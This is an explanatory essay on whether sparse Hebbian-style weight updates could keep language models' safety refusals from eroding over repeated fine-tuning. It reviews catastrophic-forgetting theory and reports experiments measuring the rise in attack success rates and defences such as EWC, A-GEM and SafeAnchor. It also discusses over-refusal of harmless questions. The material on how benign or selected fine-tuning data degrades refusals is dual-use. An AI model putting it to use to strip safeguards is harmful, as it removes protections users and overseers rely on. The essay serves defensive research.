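# Can sparse Hebbian-style weights stop safety behaviours eroding under repeated fine-tuning?

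## What would it mean to protect safety behaviours with sparse Hebbian weights?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. They later train it to refuse requests for help with, say, making a weapon or committing fraud, while still answering harmless questions. A trained disposition of this kind is a safety behaviour. Further training on new material, even harmless material, often weakens it, so that the model starts to comply with requests it used to refuse.

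One proposed remedy draws on Hebbian learning, the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of how brains store memories. In this theory, a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both cells are active together. A language model might be able to learn new tasks in a similar way, changing only a few connections at a time and basing each change only on activity at that connection. The hope is that this would leave its refusals undisturbed.

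Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) show the problem clearly in *SafeAnchor*. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 chat model from Meta that already refused harmful requests, and trained it on ordinary teaching materials, first medical exam questions, then legal reasoning, then programming, with 5,000 examples for each subject. After each round they scored the model on a scale that averages its refusal of harmful prompts, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. The score fell from 91.4 before the training to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6.

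Sequential fine-tuning is training a model on one new task after another, and safety erosion is the weakening of safety behaviours that comes with it. Safety erosion is very similar to what researchers who study learning in general already called catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. The LessWrong post *Catastrophic forgetting and safety erosion* treats the two as the same type of event, named separately by two research communities. If that is right, a method that reduces forgetting should also help preserve safety behaviours.

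### Weights, training and refusal

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine the function, and the model above has about seven billion of them. Most weights sit in rectangular tables, or matrices, and each weight sets how strongly the activity of one unit affects another. This is why weights are compared to synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

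Gradient descent sets the weights. The developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The usual one, as Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets out, adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For every weight w, the training software calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss L would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

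w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually with far less data.

Fine-tuning can train a model to refuse harmful requests. The examples pair harmful prompts with refusals and ordinary prompts with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything. Another method, direct preference optimisation, takes two replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. With both methods, the weights that produce refusals also encode grammar and medical knowledge. If the model is later fine-tuned on medical data, the loss measures only the medical answers, so a step that improves those answers lowers the loss whether or not it damages refusals.

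Guo and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the setting in their experiment, B and A together hold 131,072. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) explains that one of the two starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original behaviour. Fine-tuning still eroded the model's refusals. BA generally changes every entry of the matrix the model uses, so the change isn't sparse even though LoRA trains few weights.

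### Who keeps changing the model

Model providers are among those who fine-tune repeatedly. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new post-training, meaning training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it produces a new version of its Composer model every five hours by turning users' interactions with the current version into a reward signal and recalculating all the weights. Erosion can build up only if each update starts from the previous update's weights. A provider can avoid this buildup by going back to a clean earlier model, but must then pay to repeat the safety training.

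Customers also change models through fine-tuning as a service, the arrangement that *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) studies, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider returns a customised model. OpenAI is leaving that business. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other companies are entering it. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, runs a LoRA service called Tinker, which became generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that customers can tune Inkling on Tinker and that anyone can download its full weights. A provider can impose a protective learning rule on its own service, but someone who downloads the weights can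 train them however they like.

### The Hebbian rule

Hebb never wrote down an equation, as Gerstner, in *Hebbian Learning and Plasticity*, points out. The simplest one that fits the idea is

Δw = η · x · y

where x is the activity of the sending unit, y the activity of the receiving unit and Δw the change in the weight between them. If either unit is silent, the weight stays put. The rule is local in a precise sense: the change can depend on the two activities and on the current strength of the connection, because those are available at the synapse, and on nothing that happens at other cells.

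Compare the simplest update that an error signal drives, for a network with a single layer:

Δw = η · (t − y) · x

Here t is the target, the output the unit should have produced. If x = 1, y = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the Hebbian rule adds 0.05 to the weight whatever the target is, because its formula doesn't include t. The error-driven rule subtracts 0.05 if the target is 0, and leaves the weight unchanged if the target is 0.5, because the output is already correct.

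The gap is wider in networks with many layers, because units in the middle layers have no targets of their own. Backpropagation, which calculates the slopes for gradient descent, passes the error back from the output through every later layer to work out how much each weight contributed to it. This is called credit assignment, and it makes the change to one weight depend on many others. Safa (2024), in *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks*, gives this non-locality as the usual reason for doubting that brains learn by backpropagation.

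A Hebbian rule can still store a chosen response if something outside the rule supplies it. If the receiving units are held at the pattern for "refuse" while the sending units represent a harmful request, the product x · y records the pair. The basic rule also needs a way to limit the weights, such as a cap or gradual decay, since repeating the pair would otherwise increase them indefinitely.

The word "Hebbian" is used broadly. In the sparse coding networks that Safa surveys, the update multiplies the activities of two units, one of which computes an error. The update still counts as Hebbian because both activities are present at the connection. A network can therefore be called Hebbian whether or not it learns from its errors.

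### Three ingredients that travel together

"Sparse Hebbian weights" combines three separate ideas. Sparse activity means that only a small share of units is active for any one input, and such a representation is called a sparse code. A sparse update is a training step that changes only a small share of the weights. A local rule calculates each weight's change from signals at that connection.

Sparse activity limits which weights a Hebbian rule changes. Suppose 5 per cent of the sending units and 5 per cent of the receiving units are active. Then x · y is above zero for only 0.25 per cent of the connections, and the rule changes only those. Safa describes the result as a soft compartmentalising of the weights. If medical questions and harmful requests activate different units, medical training will hardly change the connections that produce refusals. Chen and colleagues call this general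 strategy isolation, and note the drawback that old and new learning may help each other less.

Most of that protection comes from sparse activity rather than the Hebbian rule. In ordinary gradient descent, the gradient for a weight also includes the sending unit's activity as a factor, so the weight doesn't change when that unit is silent. A Hebbian rule in a network where nearly every unit is active changes nearly every weight. An engineer can also force sparse updates on any network by training a few weights and freezing the others. If an experiment combines sparse activity, a Hebbian rule and sparse updates, and finds less forgetting, the result doesn't show which of the three caused it.

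Sparse steps can also add up to a dense change. If each of 5,000 training examples altered a different random 0.25 per cent of the weights, nearly every weight would change. Protecting refusal therefore depends on whether training on the new task keeps changing the same small set of weights, and whether refusal relies on that set.

### Four versions of the proposal

The most literal version of this idea is a network that learns everything by Hebbian rules. *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics* (Li and Choa, 2026) describes a small one, in which a single local rule updates every connection. The rule combines a Hebbian term, a stabilising term and, where a target exists, a local push towards it. The network learned two pairs of patterns and retained both when training alternated between them, but this is an easy test because alternation keeps refreshing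 the older pair. Evidence on all-Hebbian learning comes from small networks like this one and from the mathematics of associative memory, both far removed from a model that can discuss medicine and recognise a request for a poison.

A more practical design keeps a model that gradient descent has already trained, freezes it, and adds a Hebbian module for whatever comes next. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026) includes a module of this type. Its memory is a matrix M, which it updates by

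M ← γM + (1/n) · KᵀV

where K and V are two projections of the model's internal activity over n positions and γ makes older contents fade. The term KᵀV is the Hebbian product x · y for all pairs of units at once. The frozen model then reads from M as if it were extra text to attend to. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, and the training there has two phases. Backpropagation first trains the adapters that connect memory and model; only afterwards does the memory update itself without gradients. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, compared Hebbian modules with gradient-updated ones. The Hebbian modules did better at copying, regression and learning from a few examples, the gradient-updated ones at long-horizon credit assignment.

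These results show that a Hebbian add-on can work as a memory, but not that it would preserve refusals. LoRA also freezes the original weights and adds trainable ones, yet in the LoRA experiment the safety score still fell by more than half. An add-on protects refusals only if it stays inactive when a harmful request comes in, or if its activity doesn't weaken the refusal.

The Hebbian module could instead hold the safety behaviour while gradient descent trains everything else. The module would store the association between harmful requests and refusal, and later fine-tuning would not change its weights. This design is vulnerable because the module recognises a harmful request by the pattern of activity that the rest of the model produces, and fine-tuning changes that pattern. In a simple linear memory, if the input pattern keeps its length but rotates 60 degrees from the stored one, the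 response is half as strong. The relevant evidence therefore covers how much an associative memory can hold, how much distortion it tolerates, and what happens to refusal in real models when researchers protect the weights that produce it.

The remaining version replaces the local rule with gradient descent but restricts each update to a few weights, so it is only loosely Hebbian. It is the easiest version to try on a full-size language model, so fine-tuning experiments are directly relevant to it. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that constraining only the weights or only the activations is not enough to preserve safety, and they propose constraining both together. If they are right, a small change in the weights could still cause a large change in what the model refuses.

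No published experiment appears to have tested Hebbian weights, in any of these arrangements, on refusal in a language model. The case for them relies on theory and on results from small networks and related methods.

### What would count as success

A method succeeds if, after the updates, the model still refuses harmful requests, still answers harmless ones and has learned the new task. Each condition is easy to meet alone, since a model that refuses everything will refuse harmful requests, and a model that is never updated will keep all its old behaviour. Researchers usually measure responses to harmful requests by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. The counterpart for harmless requests is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

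Guo and colleagues define the goal as getting the best performance on the new subjects while keeping the safety score after every update above (1 − ε) times its original value, where ε is a small tolerance. This definition is sensible, but their eight benchmarks include no test of over-refusal, so a method could do well on them and still produce a model that refuses to answer a nurse's question about lethal doses.

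A Hebbian method has to beat well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning, because *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that better training settings alone cut an attack success rate from 16 per cent to under 5. It also has to keep beating it over repeated updates, because small losses compound. If each update preserved 97 per cent of the remaining safety behaviour, 54 per cent would be left after twenty updates, which take a little over four days on a five-hour cycle.

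## Why does training on a new task damage an old behaviour?

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported an experiment in which they taught a small neural network addition in two lessons. French (1999) describes it in the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The first lesson was the 17 sums that contain a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. Once the network got all of them right, it was trained on the 17 sums that contain a two. Within five rounds of the second lesson, correct answers on the ones fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. After five more rounds they were at 1 per cent, and by round 15 the network got none of them right.

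People forget more gradually than neural networks do. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, its recall of the first pairs collapsed.

*Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) attributes forgetting to overlap between the patterns of activity that different inputs produce in a network's middle, or hidden, units. If two inputs activate the same units, their outputs depend on the same weights, so training on one input can change the output for the other. French measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller activity at each unit and averaging the results, so (0.2, 0.1, 0.9,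 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) overlap by 0.3. A look-up table has no overlap, so changing one entry leaves the others intact, but it can't generalise from one entry to another.

French's remedy, activation sharpening, pushes the network towards patterns in which only one or two units are strongly active. At each training step it moves the most active units a fifth of the way towards 1, reduces the others by a fifth, and adjusts the incoming weights to match. French tested it on a network with eight hidden units that learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. Without sharpening, the network needed 330 training cycles on average to relearn one of the original eleven. It needed 81 with one sharpened unit, 53 with two and 175 with three, while sharpening four, half the layer, gave no benefit.

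This is early evidence only for sparse activity, because French used backpropagation rather than a Hebbian rule. According to the 1999 review, sharpening worked only when there were not too many patterns to learn, and networks with sparse codes were worse at generalising to new examples and at telling examples apart.

### What one training step does to the old loss

Overlap explains which weights two tasks share. How much harm a change to those weights does is a question for calculus.

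Let θ stand for all the weights, L_old for the loss on the old behaviour and L_new for the loss on the new task. Their gradients, the lists of slopes for every weight, are g_old and g_new. For any small change Δ in the weights, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L_old(θ + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ) + g_old·Δ + ½ ΔᵀH_old Δ

A step of gradient descent on the new task sets Δ = −ηg_new, so

L_old(θ − ηg_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η g_old·g_new + ½η² g_newᵀH_old g_new

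The first term on the right is the old loss before the step. The second is the gradient term. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the step also improves the old behaviour, but if they point in opposing directions, the step makes it worse. The last is the curvature term, which contains the Hessian H_old. This is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, and it describes how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The curvature term is large when the step goes in a direction where the old loss bends sharply upwards.

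Training on the old behaviour continues until its loss is close to a minimum, where the slope is zero. For a well-learned behaviour, g_old is therefore near zero, and the gradient term nearly vanishes whatever the new task is. The damage then has to come from the curvature term.

A network with two weights can show this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its loss is half the squared error. The old behaviour is to output 3 for the input (2, 1). Weights of (1, 1) do that, so L_old = 0 and g_old = (0, 0). The new task is to output 1 for the input (1, 2). The network currently outputs 3, an error of 2, so g_new = 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). With η = 0.1, one gradient step moves the weights to (0.8, 0.6). The output for the old input drops from 3 to 2.2, and L_old rises to ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. The gradient term is zero because g_old is zero. The Hessian of L_old has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), so the curvature term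 is ½ × 0.01 × 64 = 0.32, which accounts for the whole rise in L_old.

If the new task is instead to answer −3 to the input (1, −2), the error is again 2, and the gradient, (2, −4), is as long as before. Its product with g_old is again zero. But this step moves the weights to (0.8, 1.4), and the answer to the old input is still 3. Comparing each task's gradient with g_old therefore could not have distinguished the harmful task from the harmless one here.

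In this small network the curvature term equals ½η²e²(x_old·x_new)², where e is the error on the new task. The inner product x_old·x_new measures how much the two inputs overlap, so the formula matches French's diagnosis. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) have an inner product of 4, while (2, 1) and (1, −2) have an inner product of 0, which makes the curvature term zero.

After the first harmful step, L_old is no longer at its minimum, so the gradient term is no longer zero. The second step raises L_old by another 0.40, of which 0.32 comes from the gradient term. If training continues until the new answer is right, the weights settle at (0.6, 0.2) and L_old reaches 1.28. A lower learning rate would reach the same weights in more steps, so here it would only delay the damage.

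The same example is also a first test of sparse updates. Suppose only one of the two weights may change, and training again continues until the new answer is right.

| Weights trained | Final weights | Answer to the old input (should be 3) | Final L_old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.4 | 1.28 |
| Only w₂ | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only w₁ | (−1, 1) | −1 | 8 |

Freezing w₁ more than halves the damage, and freezing w₂ makes it six times worse. With w₂ frozen, w₁ has to change a lot because the new task depends on it only weakly, and the old answer depends strongly on w₁. A sparse update therefore reduces the damage only if it changes the right weights.

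The two tasks are compatible, since weights of (5/3, −1/3) would give both answers. But gradient descent on the new loss alone stops at the nearest weights that solve the new task, and those don't solve the old one.

### Why new updates fall in sensitive directions

The example has one sensitive direction and one safe one. A language model has billions of directions, and only a few are sensitive for any given behaviour, so a random update would do almost no harm. If 100 out of seven billion directions were sensitive, only about one part in 70 million of the update's squared length would lie in them.

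Real updates fall in the old task's high-curvature directions far more than random updates would. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained image networks on one task, calculated the Hessian, and then trained them on a second task. Nearly 10 per cent of the new update lay in the 0.06 per cent of directions with the highest curvature for the old task. This held even when the old task was image classification and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. The curvature term tracked the early rise in the old loss, while the gradient term captured little of it and sometimes predicted an improvement.

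They split the damage into three factors:

increase in L_old ≈ ½ · α · ‖Δ‖² · h

Here ‖Δ‖² is the squared distance the weights moved, h is the average curvature over all directions, and α is the alignment, which is 1 for random updates. In the experiments α was around 1,000, and forgetting would have been negligible if it had been 1.

They attribute the damage to the layers around each weight matrix. During training, a signal reaches the matrix through the earlier layers, and an error signal reaches it through the later ones. Training on the old task leaves the matrices in these layers close to low-rank, meaning they transmit a few combinations of signals strongly and almost block the rest. The new task's signals pass through the same layers, so its gradients are concentrated in the same few combinations, which the old task relies on.

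Peng and colleagues proved a lower bound on α for networks without nonlinearities. The bound is inversely proportional to the effective rank of S^(2(1−1/L)), where L is the number of layers and S holds the singular values of the old task's input–output correlation, roughly the strengths of the patterns it contains. Two patterns with strengths 10 and 1 count equally in a one-layer network, where the exponent is 0. With two layers they count as 10 and 1, and in a very deep network almost as 100 and 1. This concentration on the stronger pattern, and with it the alignment, begins at the second layer and grows with depth. The proof covers only the first step of new training, on data made by randomly rotating the old inputs, and none of the experiments used a large language model.

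This changes what overlap means in a deep network. Consider a single weight matrix. Let x be the activity that arrives at it for a given input, and b the list of numbers that express how strongly the final output depends on each unit the matrix feeds. To first order, a step on a new example changes the old output by an amount proportional to

(x_old·x_new) × (b_old·b_new)

and the contributions of all the matrices add up. French's measure covers only activity, the first factor. Existing projection methods also work on that factor, by removing from each update the part that overlaps with old activity. Peng and colleagues found that these methods cut α from about 1,000 to about 100. They then applied the same treatment to the backward signals. On a sequence of ten image tasks, one projection method lost 8.4 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks without this addition and 1.4 with it.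 Sparse activity on the input side of a matrix may therefore leave part of the interference in place unless the overlap is very close to zero.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers a more favourable case, in which the first update avoids the sensitive directions almost entirely. As the weights move, the gradient of the new task changes direction and, depending on how the new loss curves, can turn towards the sensitive directions. The drift into them then grows with the square of training time t. Damage grows with the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by 16. This is a theorem about the start of training under stated conditions. Springer, Lee and colleagues checked experimentally that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions, but did not fit the fourth power to a measured curve.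 If the theorem applies, choosing a safe set of weights once, before training, would give only temporary protection.

### When the tasks are half alike

It would be natural to expect the most forgetting between the most different tasks. Two theoretical studies find that it peaks in between.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analyse linear models like the two-weight one above, with many more weights and with the assumption that some single set of weights solves every task. They describe the similarity of two tasks by the angles between the sets of inputs they use. Forgetting is certain to be zero only if every angle is 0 or 90 degrees. For a single angle θ, with each task seen once, the worst case is

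½ cos²θ (1 − cos²θ)

The damage to the old task peaks at 0.125, when the angle between the two tasks is 45 degrees, and is about 0.015 at 10 or 80 degrees. The cosine reflects how much the tasks overlap, and the other factor reflects how much of the new task the model still has to learn. There is no damage at 90 degrees, because the tasks don't overlap, or at 0 degrees, because the old training has already taught the new task.

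Lee, Goldt and Saxe (*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, 2021) find a similar pattern in networks with a hidden layer. They train a "student" network to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then another, and vary how alike the teachers are. Forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity. They suggest this is because the student can use separate hidden units for two unrelated teachers, but is less able to separate teachers that are partly alike.

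They also distinguish two ways tasks can be alike. Sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into high and low can use the same features but different readouts (the weights that turn features into an answer). Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can share a readout. Both kinds of similarity affect forgetting, and for a given total similarity, forgetting is worst when the two kinds are about equal.

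Neither model matches refusal exactly. The student keeps separate output weights for each task, so new training never changes the old ones, but a language model produces refusals and medical answers through the same output layer. The assumption that one set of weights can solve every task also fails if the new data include examples of complying with requests the language model should refuse.

The order of tasks also affects forgetting. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which the model sees each task once and ends up forgetting almost everything. These sequences move in small steps between similar tasks and finish far from where they began. If the tasks instead repeat, in a fixed cycle or at random, forgetting shrinks towards zero as training goes on. A series of fine-tunes that never returns to refusal examples has no such guarantee.

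### Size and pretraining

The networks in the early experiments were tiny and started from random weights. Pretraining, a language model's initial training on text, might reduce catastrophic interference, and evidence for this is decades old. French's review describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. When the network later learned new examples from that domain, catastrophic interference disappeared because the examples resembled its earlier training data.

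Pretraining should shorten the distance ‖Δ‖ that the weights have to move, because useful features already exist. It could also raise the alignment α, because long training creates the low-rank structure that channels new updates into directions to which old behaviours are sensitive. Which effect is larger in a language model has to be measured, and the answer may differ between behaviours. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples and found that broad knowledge survived much better than refusal. Accuracy on science questions fell by about 10 per cent, while the attack success rate rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 per cent.

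Size alone would help if updates were random, because each sensitive direction would receive a smaller share, but this argument fails when updates are aligned. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied loss of the ability to learn, which is separate from forgetting. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in repeated cycles, and tested after each cycle how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually became worse at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters, and the delay grew more slowly than model size. These results can't settle whether larger models keep old behaviours better, but they do mean that a large model updated for long enough might fail the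 other half of the test, learning the new task.

### What this predicts for refusal

For refusal, L_old is the loss on harmful requests with refusals as the correct answers. A well-trained chat model is near the minimum of this loss, so comparing gradients should reveal little about which new data are dangerous. Guo, Chen and colleagues found this when they compared harmless examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted weakly, and examples chosen at random. All three sets damaged refusal to a similar degree. Springer and colleagues found a difference with full fine-tuning but not with LoRA. An AI judge scored the harmfulness of replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B on 100 examples that gradient matching had picked out as risky produced a score of 3.70, against 1.76 for 100 random examples.

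The curvature term should be a better guide. Springer and colleagues calculated a version of it from the total change in the weights. With full fine-tuning it generally separated the harmful data sets from the benign ones, though it missed those 100 selected examples. With LoRA it was unreliable, possibly because LoRA introduces new dominant directions that a measurement on the original model can't include.

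The similarity results suggest that a new task does the most damage when it shares features with harmful requests but calls for a different response. Answering questions about drugs or chemistry directly would be one example. Translating recipes should do less harm, and further practice at refusing should do none. The harmfulness scores fit this pattern only loosely. Full fine-tuning on maths problems raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 1.11 to 1.38, and bad medical advice raised it to 3.65, though bad advice is harmful in itself. But the same maths problems raised the score of another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 1.24 to 3.42. The subject of the data is a weak guide to the damage, which depends on the internal features a particular model uses for both the new task and the old behaviour.

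Over a series of updates, the changes in the weights add up before the curvature acts on them. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are two updates, the combined damage is

½ Δ₁ᵀHΔ₁ + ½ Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

The damage from repeated updates depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. Twenty equally large updates do about twenty times the damage of one if they are unrelated, and 400 times if they all push in the same sensitive direction. Updates from a single provider probably have something in common, such as training the model to answer every question directly, so the total damage should lie between these figures.

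That would make later updates more harmful than earlier ones, at least until there is little refusal left to lose. The Llama-2 model trained on medicine, then law, then programming lost 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points of its safety score, respectively. These growing losses fit the explanation, but they are weak evidence because each update covered a different subject.

The curvature may also change as fine-tuning continues. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that safety training had reduced the curvature for refusal roughly a hundredfold across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one of the final layer's weight matrices, while the curvature for science questions rose 1.2-fold. If each update increases the curvature for the next, damage will build up faster than the sum above implies.

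Early damage may be hard to see. A model refuses as long as refusing is more probable than complying, so the probability of refusal can fall over several updates while the refusal rate stays the same. A developer who tracks only the refusal rate could miss this decline until the rate suddenly collapses.

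## How much safety is lost over a series of fine-tunes, and how much do existing methods save?

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. Most later work also looked at a single fine-tune, but two studies from 2026 followed models through a series of fine-tunes.

In Guo and colleagues' Llama-2 experiment, the safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 after training on medicine, law and programming. It then fell to 32.7 after finance and 24.9 after general science. The refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts makes up a third of this score, and truthfulness and freedom from bias make up the rest. Losing every refusal would therefore lower the score by at most 33.3 points. The first three subjects lowered it by 47.8, so the model must also have become less truthful or more biased.

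Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured refusal on its own. They trained two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on programming, summarising German texts and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples of each, in all six possible orders. After each task they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of 240 harmful requests the model complied with. Averaged over the six orders, this rate rose from 52.1 to 68.7 per cent for Mistral and from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent for Llama-3. Both models became less safe in every order.

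Llama-3's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 per cent, depending on the order of the tasks. Training on science questions first raised the rate to only 10.4 per cent, but the two orders that ended with science questions finished at 47.7 per cent on average. A later task can also reverse some of the damage. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9 to 57.9 per cent when it trained on programming last. Guo and colleagues found much less variation, with final safety scores between 40.5 and 44.9 across their six orders. However, their score averages refusal with two other properties, so it may hide swings in refusal.

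Safety can erode even when all the fine-tuning data is on the same subject. Three rounds of fine-tuning on programming data, 5,000 examples in all, raised the attack success rate by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama-3.

The unprotected models also refused fewer harmless requests. Llama-3 originally refused 72.4 per cent of a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, but only 12.3 per cent after the three tasks. Fine-tuning had made it more likely to answer harmful and harmless questions alike, so a method that restores its refusals of harmful questions could easily restore its refusals of harmless ones too.

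### Safety training first or last

Developers normally train for safety before customers add their own tasks. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this order matters. Each run trained Llama-2-7B on one safety task and one question-answering task, and both orders were tested. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark. None of these tasks tests refusal directly.

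In all nine pairings of a safety task with another task, the model forgot more of the safety task when it learned that first than it forgot of the other task when the order was reversed. The average losses were 17.9 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively. In the pairing with the largest gap, accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by 43 points after training on school science, while the science score fell by one point in the reverse order. After training on each of the three question-answering tasks, the model's ability to recognise toxic statements declined most for statements about Muslims.

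Ung and colleagues attribute the difference to the curvature of the old loss. Curvature at the end of the first round of training accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in later forgetting across the six tasks, and it was highest for the toxicity and stereotype tasks.

Putting safety training last would solve the problem for one update, but a provider that updates its model repeatedly would have to retrain for safety each time. This retraining might need little data. In these experiments, a third round of training on 5 per cent of the safety data, about 113 examples, almost restored the original scores.

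### Penalising changes to important weights

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that the best-known methods for reducing forgetting were designed to preserve performance on earlier tasks rather than safety behaviours. One of these methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), already borrows from the brain. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017 and modelled it on synaptic consolidation, a process that makes the synapses behind existing memories harder to change.

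To protect refusal with EWC, the training software first stores a copy of the safe model's weights, θ_safe. It then runs safety examples through the model and estimates an importance F for every weight. F is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the correct response as that weight changes. During fine-tuning, the software minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

The second term acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value. More important weights have stiffer springs, and λ sets the overall strength.

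In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, EWC recovered less than a fifth of the 47.8 points that plain LoRA had lost, raising the final score from 43.6 to 52.1. *Unforgotten Safety* reports a test with a single fine-tune, in which Llama-2-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned on school maths or on programming. After maths, the attack success rate was 66.0 per cent without protection and 44.8 per cent with EWC. After programming, EWC cut the rate from 46.4 to 8.7 per cent, but it also held back the new learning, lowering the programming score from 20.7 to 8.5.

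The earlier network with two weights shows one reason for these results. It had to output 3 for the input (2, 1) and then learn to output 1 for (1, 2). The curvature of the old loss gives w₁ an importance of 4 and w₂ an importance of 1. If the springs are weak enough for the network to learn the new task fully, the weights move from (1, 1) to about (0.88, 0.06). The old answer falls from 3 to 1.82 and the old loss rises to 0.69, compared with 1.28 after ordinary training.

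Weights of (5/3, −1/3) would solve both tasks. Reaching them means raising w₁ and lowering w₂ so that their effects on the old answer cancel out. EWC penalises each change separately, so its penalty for this solution is almost four times its penalty for the one that forgets. The pull on each weight depends only on that weight's importance, current value and stored value, so this part of EWC is local once the importances are known. That locality is also why EWC can't account for changes that cancel out.

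### Removing the harmful part of an update

Gradient projection works on combinations of weights instead. The version called A-GEM keeps a small store of safety examples and calculates their gradient, g_safe, alongside the gradient of the new task, g_new. If g_new·g_safe is negative, a step on the new task would make the model less safe, so the method removes the conflicting part:

g_new ← g_new − (g_new·g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe

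For a well-learned behaviour, g_safe starts near zero, so this comparison is poor at detecting the first damage. A-GEM still did well in the tests in *Unforgotten Safety*, with attack success rates of 0.9 per cent after fine-tuning on maths and 0.4 per cent after programming. This may be because a little early damage makes g_safe larger, and the method can then correct the damage. When a tenth of the maths data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, the attack success rate rose to 16.6 per cent.

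SafeAnchor, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, removes a whole set of sensitive directions from every update. It first runs 500 safety examples through the model and collects their gradients for each LoRA layer. It then finds the directions along which these gradients are largest. In a layer with 131,072 trainable numbers, about eight directions accounted for 90 per cent of the total. If the columns of a matrix V hold those directions, the method changes the gradient of the new task to

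g_new ← g_new − VVᵀg_new

In the two-weight network, the only sensitive direction is (2, 1). Removing it from the first gradient, (2, 4), leaves (−1.2, 2.4). Steps against this remaining gradient raise w₁ and lower w₂ until they reach (5/3, −1/3), so the network learns the new task and forgets nothing. A language model can't match this exactly, partly because its sensitive directions move during training. SafeAnchor therefore recalculates them after each subject. After three subjects, their average cosine similarity with the original directions was 0.82, where 1 would mean no movement.

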